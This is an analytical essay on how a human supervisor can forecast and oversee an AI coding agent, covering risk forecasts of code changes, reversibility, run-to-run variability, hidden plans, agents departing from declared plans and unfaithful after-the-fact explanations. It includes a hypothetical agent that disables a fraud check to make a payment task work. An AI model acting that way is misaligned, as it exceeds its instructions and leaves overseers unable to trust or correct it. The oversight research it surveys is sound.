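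The kinds of damage a forecast covers limit its hit rate. Suppose half of all damaging changes involve payments, and the engineer forecasts those perfectly, with no false alarms, but has no forecast for the rest. Her weekly cost is $10,200. It would be much lower with a mediocre forecast that covered every kind of damage and had an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

### When the forecast becomes worthless

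The forecast divides the week's changes into two groups. A flagged change has a 14% chance of being bad, and an unflagged one has a 0.45% chance. The forecast helps the engineer only if she should treat the two groups differently. If a bad change does less than about $713 of damage, even flagged changes aren't worth a $100 review, and she should hold none. If it does more than about $22,150, even unflagged changes are worth reviewing, and she should hold them all.

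Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, states the two conditions in general form:

H/F > φ and (1 − H)/(1 − F) < φ, where φ = [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − s)/s]

Here α is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss, and s is the share of cases where the harmful event occurs. If the first condition holds, acting on the forecast is better than never acting. If the second holds, it is better than always acting. In the engineer's case α and s are both 0.02, so φ is 1. H/F is 8 and (1 − H)/(1 − F) is 0.22, so both conditions hold easily. If the damage falls to $500, φ rises to 12, which is greater than H/F, and the first condition fails.

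The same forecast can therefore be valuable to one person and useless to another. Richardson shows this with rain forecasts made five days ahead. People for whom protection cost about 0.3 of the possible loss could get up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those for whom it cost less than 0.2 or more than 0.6 of the loss got none. He recommends giving people probabilities instead of a yes or no, so that each can apply their own threshold. The engineer could hold payment changes once the risk reaches 2%, and help-page changes, where a failure does perhaps $500 of damage, only once it reaches 20%.

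Real forecasts of harmful software changes vary widely in quality. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, linked incident reports at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, to the changes that caused them. Their data had 149 harmful changes and 2,831 harmless ones, matching the 5% of changes that cause incidents there. A language model that read each change, given a few labelled examples, caught 78% of the harmful ones, and 16% of its alarms were right. The counts imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%. A statistical model that used measurements of the code, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, caught 79%, and 93% of its alarms were right. With the engineer's costs, her weekly total would be about $9,000 with the language model and $4,600 with the statistical model. Nearly all the difference comes from false alarms, since the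 two models caught almost the same share of harmful changes.

These results may overstate how well the statistical model works. The harmful changes were few and came from the forty software packages with the most of them, and on changes to public Apache projects only 69% of the model's alarms were correct. Kurup and colleagues also do not test whether an AI agent's mistakes leave the same signs in the code. Their models read the finished change, so their forecasts can help the engineer decide what to release but not whom to call before the agent starts.

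*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker forecasts at Meta. Holding the 10% of changes that a regression model rated riskiest would have caught 27.9% of severe faults, and holding the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. With a language model trained on past faults, the figures were about 42% and 89%. If the engineer's bad changes were as hard to spot, holding the tenth of her changes that the language model rated riskiest would cost her about $13,500 a week, and holding the riskiest half about $12,200. She would still save money, but she would have to review a hundred changes a week.

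The calculation also assumes that the engineer's reviews are perfect and that she heeds every alarm. If her reviews catch only half the faults, holding a change is worth the cost only if its risk is above 4%, and the weekly cost with the original forecast rises to $14,280. Holding everything then costs $30,000, more than holding nothing. If the reviews are perfect but she ignores half the alarms, the weekly cost is $13,140.

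People do stop heeding alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, observe that the villagers in the fable gave up when about two thirds of the alarms had been false, and suggest that nobody had weighed the effort of responding against the damage a wolf could do. The engineer's forecast is wrong in 86% of its alarms. She might do better with a forecast that flags 60% of bad changes and 3% of good ones, if she gave its eight alarms a week her full attention. That would cost $8,828, which is more than the original forecast costs if she heeds every alarm but much less than it costs if she ignores half of them.

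A company that worries more about an occasional very large loss than about its average loss should accept more false alarms. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs about one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the loss in an unusually bad month was lowest at 23%. Under his assumptions about the forecast, accepting the additional false alarms raises the hit rate from about 47% to 75%.

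### Reversal as a substitute for foresight

If failed payments cost the company $500 a minute, Tuesday's ten minutes of them cost the $5,000 used in the calculation. Suppose that, instead of improving her forecasts, she improves the alarm and the undo command so that a fault lasts three minutes. The four bad changes then cost $6,000 a week if she holds nothing, slightly less than the total with the forecast and ten-minute faults. With both the forecast and three-minute faults, the total is $3,480. If she can undo a fault in one minute, holding nothing costs $2,000 and using the forecast costs $2,680, so the forecast is no longer worth her time.

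Meta's rules follow this logic. Abreu and colleagues report that the company normally holds no changes on grounds of predicted risk. It holds the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to repair faults, and 50% in periods of very heavy use, such as around Black Friday. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that another large technology company, left unnamed, used to forbid all changes in the holiday season but has since moved to a system that balances risk against productivity.

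Irreversible damage has the opposite effect on the requirement. The next table keeps the 2% rate of bad changes and the $100 review cost but varies the size of the damage. The last column gives the hit rate above which a forecast with a 10% false-alarm rate beats the cheaper of the two simple policies.

| Damage per bad change | Never hold | Always hold | Forecast (80%, 10%) | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
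| $500 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,680 | None is high enough |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $6,280 | Above 10% |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $42,280 | Above 91% |
| $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $402,280 | Above 99% |

If each fault costs $500,000, letting any change through unreviewed makes sense only if the engineer would miss fewer than one bad change in a hundred. None of the models that Kurup and colleagues or Abreu and colleagues tested met that threshold.

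She can avoid this requirement by identifying actions she couldn't undo instead of predicting the agent's mistakes. She may not be able to say which database command will go wrong, but the harness can recognise every command that deletes data, because it receives each command before running it. If twenty changes a week include a deletion, reviewing all twenty costs $2,000. Automatically copying the data before each deletion would make even that review unnecessary in most cases.

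Reversing an agent's action requires someone to notice the fault and the person on duty to be able to repair it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a problem to a human achieves little if that human lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. An engineer who relies on quickly undoing an agent's actions needs fewer forecasts, but she has to be awake and available when a fault occurs.

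### Must the supervisor and the agent predict each other?

The forecasts so far have been the engineer's predictions of the agent, but researchers who study teamwork ask for prediction in both directions. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* lists four requirements for joint activity: the participants agree to work together, can predict one another, can direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, call the second requirement interpredictability.

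Suppose the engineer holds a payment change at noon, to release it at four in the morning. An agent that doesn't account for the hold may spend the afternoon building ten more changes on top of that change. If she then rejects the original, she has to throw away all eleven.

People can also work together while one of them is being unpredictable, as long as the others know. *Ten challenges* gives the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, who turns on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to expect the usual behaviour. An agent that marked a run as a departure from its normal route would give the engineer the same kind of warning, and she could review that run more closely even though she could not predict where it would go.

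The requirement applies only to closely intertwined work, so the engineer's coping on Tuesday without predicting anything doesn't refute it. She and the agent are engaged in joint activity in that strong sense when they both edit the payment service on the same afternoon, but not when the agent rewrites the help pages while she does something else.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work with people. Designers break the work into small tasks and record who can do each one and who could help. Some of the resulting relationships are required because one party can't do the task alone. Others are optional, such as a person checking an object that the robot sometimes fails to recognise. For each relationship they choose to support, the designers work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

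They define predictability to mean that an agent's actions should be "predictable enough that others can reasonably rely on them" in planning their own. They want designers to aim for enough predictability rather than the maximum, partly because too much information can be as troublesome as too little. Another reason, given in *Ten challenges*, is that improving predictability, sending signals and monitoring one another all take time and energy, and the effort can become excessive.

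The method helps the engineer find where she needs to predict the agent, but it doesn't help her decide how much prediction is enough. For that she still needs figures like the $100 and the $5,000. The evidence for the method is also indirect. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with their results in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which 26 teams attempted three tasks. A contest compares whole designs, so it can't isolate what predictability contributed. Not everyone treats predictability as a separate requirement. *How to make automated systems team players* names only observability and directability, and counts seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability.

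### Agents more capable than their supervisors

Some writers think the engineer's forecasts must fail once the agent becomes cleverer than she is. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof about a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that nobody can accurately predict it.

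Predicting an agent's decisions requires being as smart as the agent only if the person predicts all of them unaided. A weak chess player can often foresee that a champion will recapture a queen without being able to play like a champion. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an encyclopedia entry that makes a similar argument about the chess computer Deep Blue, restricts the claim to prediction without the help of a machine. With such help, the engineer could let the agent carry out a task on a copy of the company's system and watch what it does. She could then forecast its actions without any special cleverness, but the forecast would be accurate only if the agent did the same thing on the live system.

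Yampolskiy claims less than the title of his paper might suggest. He concludes that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions precisely and consistently, but he accepts that people can do better than chance. The engineer's forecast, with its 80% and 10% figures, is neither precise nor consistent, yet it saves her $13,720 a week. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can compute by any shortcut, some of which are still predictable at a coarser level of description. This gives a supervisor a reason to try less detailed predictions before giving up on prediction.

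Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for the decisions that need the most detail. If the engineer can approve a database command only by working out for herself what the best command would be, she won't be able to anticipate an agent that finds better ones than she can. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but offers no measurements to support it.

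*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay whose argument also appears in the work of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that a weaker mind can't predict a stronger one's exact moves but can still predict some things about it. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

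The essay makes the point precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. The difference comes from your belief that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to a win, which your forecasts of individual moves don't include. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it found something you overlooked, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

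This lets the engineer make long-range forecasts of outcomes, such as that francs will work by Friday. These forecasts should become more accurate as agents improve, even if she understands their methods less and less. She may also need fewer forecasts of failure. If the share of bad changes falls from 2% to 0.2%, the old forecast is no longer worth using, because it costs $2,428 a week with its 10% false alarm rate, while holding no changes costs $2,000.

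She can also interpret surprises, but she learns little from them unless she knows how capable the agent is. If a strong agent opens the tax module during the francs task, it may have noticed that prices in francs need a different tax rate, whereas a weak agent may be lost.

The chess argument leaves out what happens on the way to the goal. In chess only the result counts, so a player who wins has no reason to regret sacrificing a queen. A company's software is full of things that people still need after the task is finished. Suppose the fraud check rejects payments in francs, and the agent gets them working by turning the check off. The engineer correctly predicted that customers would be able to pay in francs by Friday, but the company is now open to fraud in every currency.

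Yampolskiy stresses this problem, writing that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state and that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. He doesn't demonstrate this, and even if it is true, we still wouldn't know how often a capable agent would take an unsafe path. But it does show that we can't simply transfer our confidence from watching a strong player to an agent at work. The engineer has to know something about the agent's route to forecast its side effects.

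Deep Blue's programmers also knew the goal more precisely. They had written the criterion it used to choose moves, whereas the engineer has written only the instruction "let customers pay in Swiss francs" and expects the agent to understand that this includes keeping the fraud check on. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people know the overall goal only in abstract terms. If a goal leaves out something that matters, an agent's greater skill in reaching the goal doesn't assure the supervisor that the agent will respect what was left out.

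Chess also allows a kind of forecast that doesn't depend on the player's ability. Nobody could predict where Deep Blue would move its bishop, but everyone knew that a bishop on a white square would stay on white squares, because the rules allow nothing else. *Ten challenges* recommends policies that similarly limit what an agent may do and that people can change without rewriting the agent. If the harness blocks every attempt to change the fraud check, the engineer can forecast that the check will still be on in the morning, however clever the agent is. This forecast covers only what the policy controls, so it would not have helped her with the tax module.

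## Variation between runs of the same task

Before the agent works on the live system, the engineer can let it try the Swiss francs task on a copy. Even if it edits the payment service there, it may do something different tonight with the same instruction and code.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "payment" a 70% probability and "currency" 30% as the next word of a search command, the agent will search for different things in different runs and then read different files.

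Many models let users reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input produces the same output. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users change this setting.

Temperature zero doesn't remove all the variation in practice either. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the addition. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and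 a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens it chooses.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that this variation arises mainly because a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the graphics chip divides up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. The engineer's result thus depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which she can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this isn't the main cause, because the operations a model normally uses to produce text give identical results when they receive identical inputs.

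To measure the effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The full answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

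After the company rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) confirms the cause and builds a similar fix into SGLang, a program for running language models. An engineer whose company runs its own model could use this fix, but one who rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers.

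Repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same output only for the same input, and much of an agent's input comes from its tools. A web page may have changed since yesterday, a test server may time out, or a colleague may have renamed a file. Rabanser and colleagues imitated such events by making a fifth of the tool calls fail and, in a separate test, by changing the format of dates and the names of data fields. Most of the agents succeeded almost as often as before, but they may still have taken different steps, since an agent can recover from a failed search by trying again or by looking somewhere else.

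### How small differences add up

Suppose an agent makes its usual choice at each decision 95% of the time, regardless of its earlier choices. It would then follow its usual path through 20 decisions in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) and through 50 decisions in about 8%.

| Usual choice at each decision | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
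| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

The agent would have to make the usual choice 98.6% of the time to follow the usual path in half of its 50-decision runs. The Feynman answers show the same effect on a smaller scale. Their most common text was about as rare as it would have been if 99.75% of the answers had followed the usual choice at each of the 1,000 tokens.

The calculation exaggerates the difficulty by counting every departure from the usual path as permanent. An agent that reads the files in an unusual order may be back on that path two steps later. But a departure may also lead to more departures, because the agent chooses each action based on everything it has already done.

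Rare choices also add up over many decisions. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful at each decision, a run of 50 decisions has a 4.9% chance of including at least one harmful act. With 200 runs a week, the engineer should expect this in about ten of them. She can forecast that number, but she can't predict which runs will be affected or when in a run the harmful act will happen.

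### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary by running each one five times on the same tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and set the temperature to zero where they could. The tasks came from two sets, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

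They define consistency by four measures, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most consistent.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate | Success or failure |
| Types of action | 1 − average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | How often each type of action occurs |
| Order of actions | 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run) between pairs of runs | The sequence of actions |
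| Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) | Money, time, number of calls and so on |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if two runs use each type of action in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. For example, one run on the francs task might consist of a search, four file readings, an edit, a test and a release, while another makes the edit after the second reading but is otherwise the same. Both contain the same actions, so the pair scores 1 for types. It scores 0.75 for order, because turning one sequence of eight actions into the other takes two replacements.

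The resource score falls as an agent's costs and times vary more between runs. If the standard deviation of each is a quarter of its mean, the agent scores exp(−0.25), or 0.78.

The outcome measure changed between versions of the paper. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula in the preprint overstated the variance of the five runs, so every task with both successes and failures scored zero. A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The preprint's outcome scores therefore make agents look more erratic than the corrected scores do. The team also closed three loopholes through which agents could find the GAIA answers, such as a file that contained them.

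### What the agents did

The next table shows the scores of GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding GAIA page, *Benchmark*. The last column gives the lowest and highest GAIA scores among all 15 agents.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on GAIA | All agents on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 79.5% | 62.8% | 12.9% to 79.2% |
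| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| Types of action | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| Resources | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA means that it both succeeded and failed on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result and either 0.36 or 0.04 if the results are mixed, so the exact share depends on how the mixed results were split. Even the agents that scored 0.84 had mixed results on between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five to seven of the 26 tasks.

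One agent solved only 12.9% of the GAIA tasks but scored 0.84 for outcomes, the same as three agents that solved more than two thirds of them.

Every agent was more consistent in the types of action it used than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and infer that agents choose their tools more consistently than they plan and carry out their work. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. That would explain why GPT-5.5 solved nearly five times as many GAIA tasks as the weakest agent but had the least repeatable routes of all 15 agents.

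Newer models solve more tasks without becoming much more consistent. Over the 24 months the study covers, overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of agents' confidence ratings, improved slightly on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. According to the dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any model released after May 2026, so the pattern may not hold for the newest agents.

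This evidence is limited, because Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and tested one scaffold on each. They also warn that agents run at temperature zero may look more reliable than they are in normal use, where a higher temperature sometimes produces better work. Still, the difference between τ-bench and GAIA suggests that a supervisor will find it easier to predict an agent working as an airline clerk, with a few tools and a rulebook, than one doing web research, which can go almost anywhere.

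Tasks also rarely recur word for word. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the GAIA instructions without changing their meaning, the least robust agent kept only 66% of its original success rate and the most robust kept all of it. The engineer may therefore get a different result when a colleague rewords a task she gave the agent last month.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

If an agent could tell which of its runs were likely to fail, the engineer could concentrate on those. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the result was correct. They scored the ratings in three ways.

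Calibration compares confidence with success. Tasks are sorted into groups by confidence, and the score is 1 minus the average difference between each group's average confidence and its share of successes, with larger groups weighted more. Discrimination is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5. The third score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

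An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in every result is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the engineer choose which results to check.

Calibration improved considerably in recent models. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.38 to 0.97, and GPT-5.5 had the second best at 0.88. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and got worse in some of the newest models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 on GAIA and 0.72 on τ-bench, though the τ-bench score is based on only about 27 failed runs. Rabanser and colleagues judge that most agents' ratings on τ-bench were no better than chance at identifying which runs to trust, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

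The combined score can show how much an agent adds to what its supervisor could infer from its record. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.5 solves 79.5% of τ-bench tasks, and forecast a 79.5% chance of success on every task, would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 after seeing each finished task. On GAIA, the constant forecast scores 0.77 and the agent scores 0.80.

Even weak ratings can save money. Suppose the agent's ratings separate its bad changes from its good ones with a discrimination of 0.76, and the ratings of each group form bell curves of equal width. By reviewing the changes with the lowest ratings, the engineer could catch 69% of the bad changes while also reviewing 31% of the good ones. With her usual $100 reviews and $5,000 faults, she would pay about $12,500 a week instead of $20,000.

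### Do failures become more erratic on longer tasks?

The growth calculation suggests that longer runs should vary more, and there is evidence that errors do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. An agent that always rounds the exchange rate the wrong way has only bias, while one that rounds wrongly in one run, forgets the tax in the next and breaks the checkout page in a third has high variance. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Making a model larger didn't reliably help, and in several experiments the larger models' failures were more erratic.

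Results were less uniform on GAIA, which sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. Costs became less predictable on harder tasks for most models, but outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. Rabanser and colleagues think some models became more consistent because they failed the hard tasks every time. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, since an agent can fail every time but in a different way each time. A list of last month's mistakes therefore helps the engineer predict the agent's mistakes on short tasks better than on long ones.

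### Variation that does and doesn't matter

Variation between runs harms a forecast only if it changes what the supervisor is forecasting. Suppose the agent tries the francs task ten times on a copy of the system, reading the files in a different order each time but always editing the payment service. The engineer only needs to know whether it will edit the payment service, so the order doesn't matter to her. But if it edits the payment service in six runs and a list of currencies in the other four, she can't be sure whether tonight's run will need a colleague on call, even if all ten runs succeed.

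The engineer can't tell from consistency scores which case she is in. One of the scores counts types of action, so it may treat an edit to the payment service the same as an edit to the help pages. The order of actions may matter little when the agent reads files but a great deal when it copies a table and then deletes it, since the reverse order leaves nothing to copy. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the two trajectory measures also compare only successful runs, so they don't cover the sequences of actions that led to failure. The engineer would have to count the one event she cares about in her own logs.

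Some variation is useful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better with an obstacle than one that always takes the same route. Variation also makes it worth retrying a failed task. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will almost certainly succeed, though all five will do so only 33% of the time. One success is enough for an engineer who can run the task on a copy and test the results, but an airline whose agent deals with each customer once needs every attempt to succeed.

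### Planning with a known spread

A supervisor who can't predict a single run may still know how often each outcome occurs across runs, which is enough for many decisions. Suppose having a colleague on call costs $300 and saves $2,000 on average whenever the agent edits the payment service. Having the colleague on call is then worthwhile if the chance of an edit is above 15%. The supervisor should arrange it whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so the extra certainty wouldn't change her decision.

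With a 60% chance of an edit, she would lose an average of $1,200 per task if she took no precaution, so she calls the colleague every time and spends $300. If she knew in advance which course the agent would take, she would call the colleague only when necessary and spend $180 on average. The variation therefore costs her $120 per task, which is the most she should pay for a way to predict the agent's course.

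The same reasoning applies to time. If a task takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of half an hour, she can allow two hours for it and it will rarely take longer. Differences from random sampling largely cancel out over many tasks, as in her monthly count of payment changes, but a change to a website's layout may disrupt every run on the same day.

A supervisor needs many runs to learn how much an agent's behavior varies. If the agent has a 60% chance of editing the payment service, a single rehearsal and the live run will agree on whether it does so only 52% of the time. If ten rehearsals all go the same way, the chance that the next one will differ could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, the supervisor needs 59 rehearsals without an exception. That may be practical for a task the agent repeats every night, but hardly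 for one it will do only once.

The supervisor can learn more from her records by grouping similar tasks, such as those that add a currency or change a tax rate, and counting how often the tasks in each group led the agent to the payment service. Alternatively, the company can reduce the variation between runs by making the agent follow a fixed procedure. Either way, she has to start counting again when the company replaces the model.

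## Plans the supervisor cannot see

The engineer can estimate from old logs and rehearsals how often a currency task takes the agent into the payment service. She would like to read the agent's plan to know what it will do tonight, but she can't always. The agent may decide one step at a time and have no plan yet. It may have a plan that never reaches her screen. Or it may show her a plan and then do something else.

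### When there is no plan yet

In ReAct, a common version of the agent's loop, the model chooses one action at a time. If the agent hasn't yet chosen between the payment service and the list of currencies, a better display wouldn't help the engineer, because there is no choice to show.

The engineer can still forecast the agent's habits. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, using four language models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training. She can expect a familiar order of work, perhaps a search, some reading, an edit and a test. But these workflows were often incomplete, fitted too closely to particular tasks or applied inconsistently, so they are a poor guide to what an agent will do on an unusual task.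 Her counts of past runs are still useful, and so are forecasts about anything the harness blocks.

A supervisor can predict the agent's next step or two. When a test fails with an error in the tax module, for example, the agent will probably open the tax module next. But she can predict this only seconds in advance, which is enough time if the harness halts the agent for approval, but not if she has to find a colleague to cover the night.

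### When the plan stays hidden

A model can plan part of its output before writing it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The model was writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, its internal state already represented a candidate for the last word of the second line, and it then wrote the line to lead to that word. A line of verse is short, so this doesn't show that agents carry hidden plans for a whole afternoon. Plans can also be hidden for more ordinary reasons, such as a harness that keeps the agent's to-do list in a file the engineer never opens.

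Here she can forecast some of the agent's decisions from its answers to questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that estimated a model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probabilities and used them to predict its decisions. For highly capable models in three domains, the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. They also put pairs of outputs in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the francs task, the engineer could ask the agent how likely the payment service is to reject francs. If the answer is 95%, she should probably expect an edit there. But the experiment covered decisions requested in a prompt, which are much simpler than a long run in which the agent keeps discovering new facts.

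### When the agent departs from its plan

A displayed plan helps a supervisor forecast an agent's actions only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan for each task and then carry out the task in an ordinary ReAct loop, with the plan in the model's input. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every step their checking program could score, in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. The table gives the lowest and highest share of plans kept among the three models.

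| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

The agents kept longer plans less often. In software repair, which is closest to the engineer's case, they kept at most a quarter of their plans. But the test is strict, because a plan counts as kept only if the agent carries out every step in its place. An agent with a 76% chance of doing that at each step would keep only about a quarter of its five-step plans. An engineer who cares about a single step may therefore be able to trust the plan more than the table suggests.

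The measurements are also rough. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and the program's agreement with them was about as weak. None of the three models was among the most capable of 2026, and stronger ones may keep their plans better.

A sensible-looking plan didn't mean the task would succeed either. When Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans, the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18.

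The engineer can still use an unreliable plan if she knows how often it misleads her. In the on-call example, the agent edits the payment service in 60% of runs, and paying $300 for a colleague is worthwhile if the chance of an edit is above 15%. Suppose the plan mentions the payment service in 90% of the runs that go on to edit it and in 20% of the others. When the plan omits the service, the chance of an edit is still about 16%, so she should call him whatever the plan contains. If the plan mentioned the service in 95% of the runs that edit it, that chance would be about 9%. She could then skip the call when the plan omits the service, saving $45 per task on average. She has to compare old plans with the logs to find out how reliable the plans are.

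### Why an explanation afterwards comes too late

Suppose the engineer asks the agent after Tuesday's failure why it altered the payment service, and it answers that a discount code had broken price rounding. This helps her with feedback, because she can check that reversing the change removed the fault and look for the same rounding elsewhere. But like the agents' confidence ratings, the explanation comes too late to prevent the failure.

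The explanation can help with feedforward only in later runs, and only if it contains a rule that applies beyond this one case. "A discount code broke the rounding" explains only Tuesday's edit, but "I edit the payment service whenever a task affects the rounding of prices" would let the supervisor schedule next month's tasks, if it were true. However, the model generates the explanation on request, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the edit.

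*Self-CTRL* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps a user or a program predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is foolish, but stating it accurately would be a good explanation, because a supervisor could then predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

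### Do explanations improve forecasts?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a test of this kind for explanations in ordinary language. It measures a property they called counterfactual simulatability. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a set of questions. Language models then wrote related questions, called counterfactuals, and people inferred from each explanation how the original model would answer them. If the explanation didn't imply any answer, the question didn't count. An explanation's precision is the share of these inferences that were correct.

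When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly isn't hard to find there.

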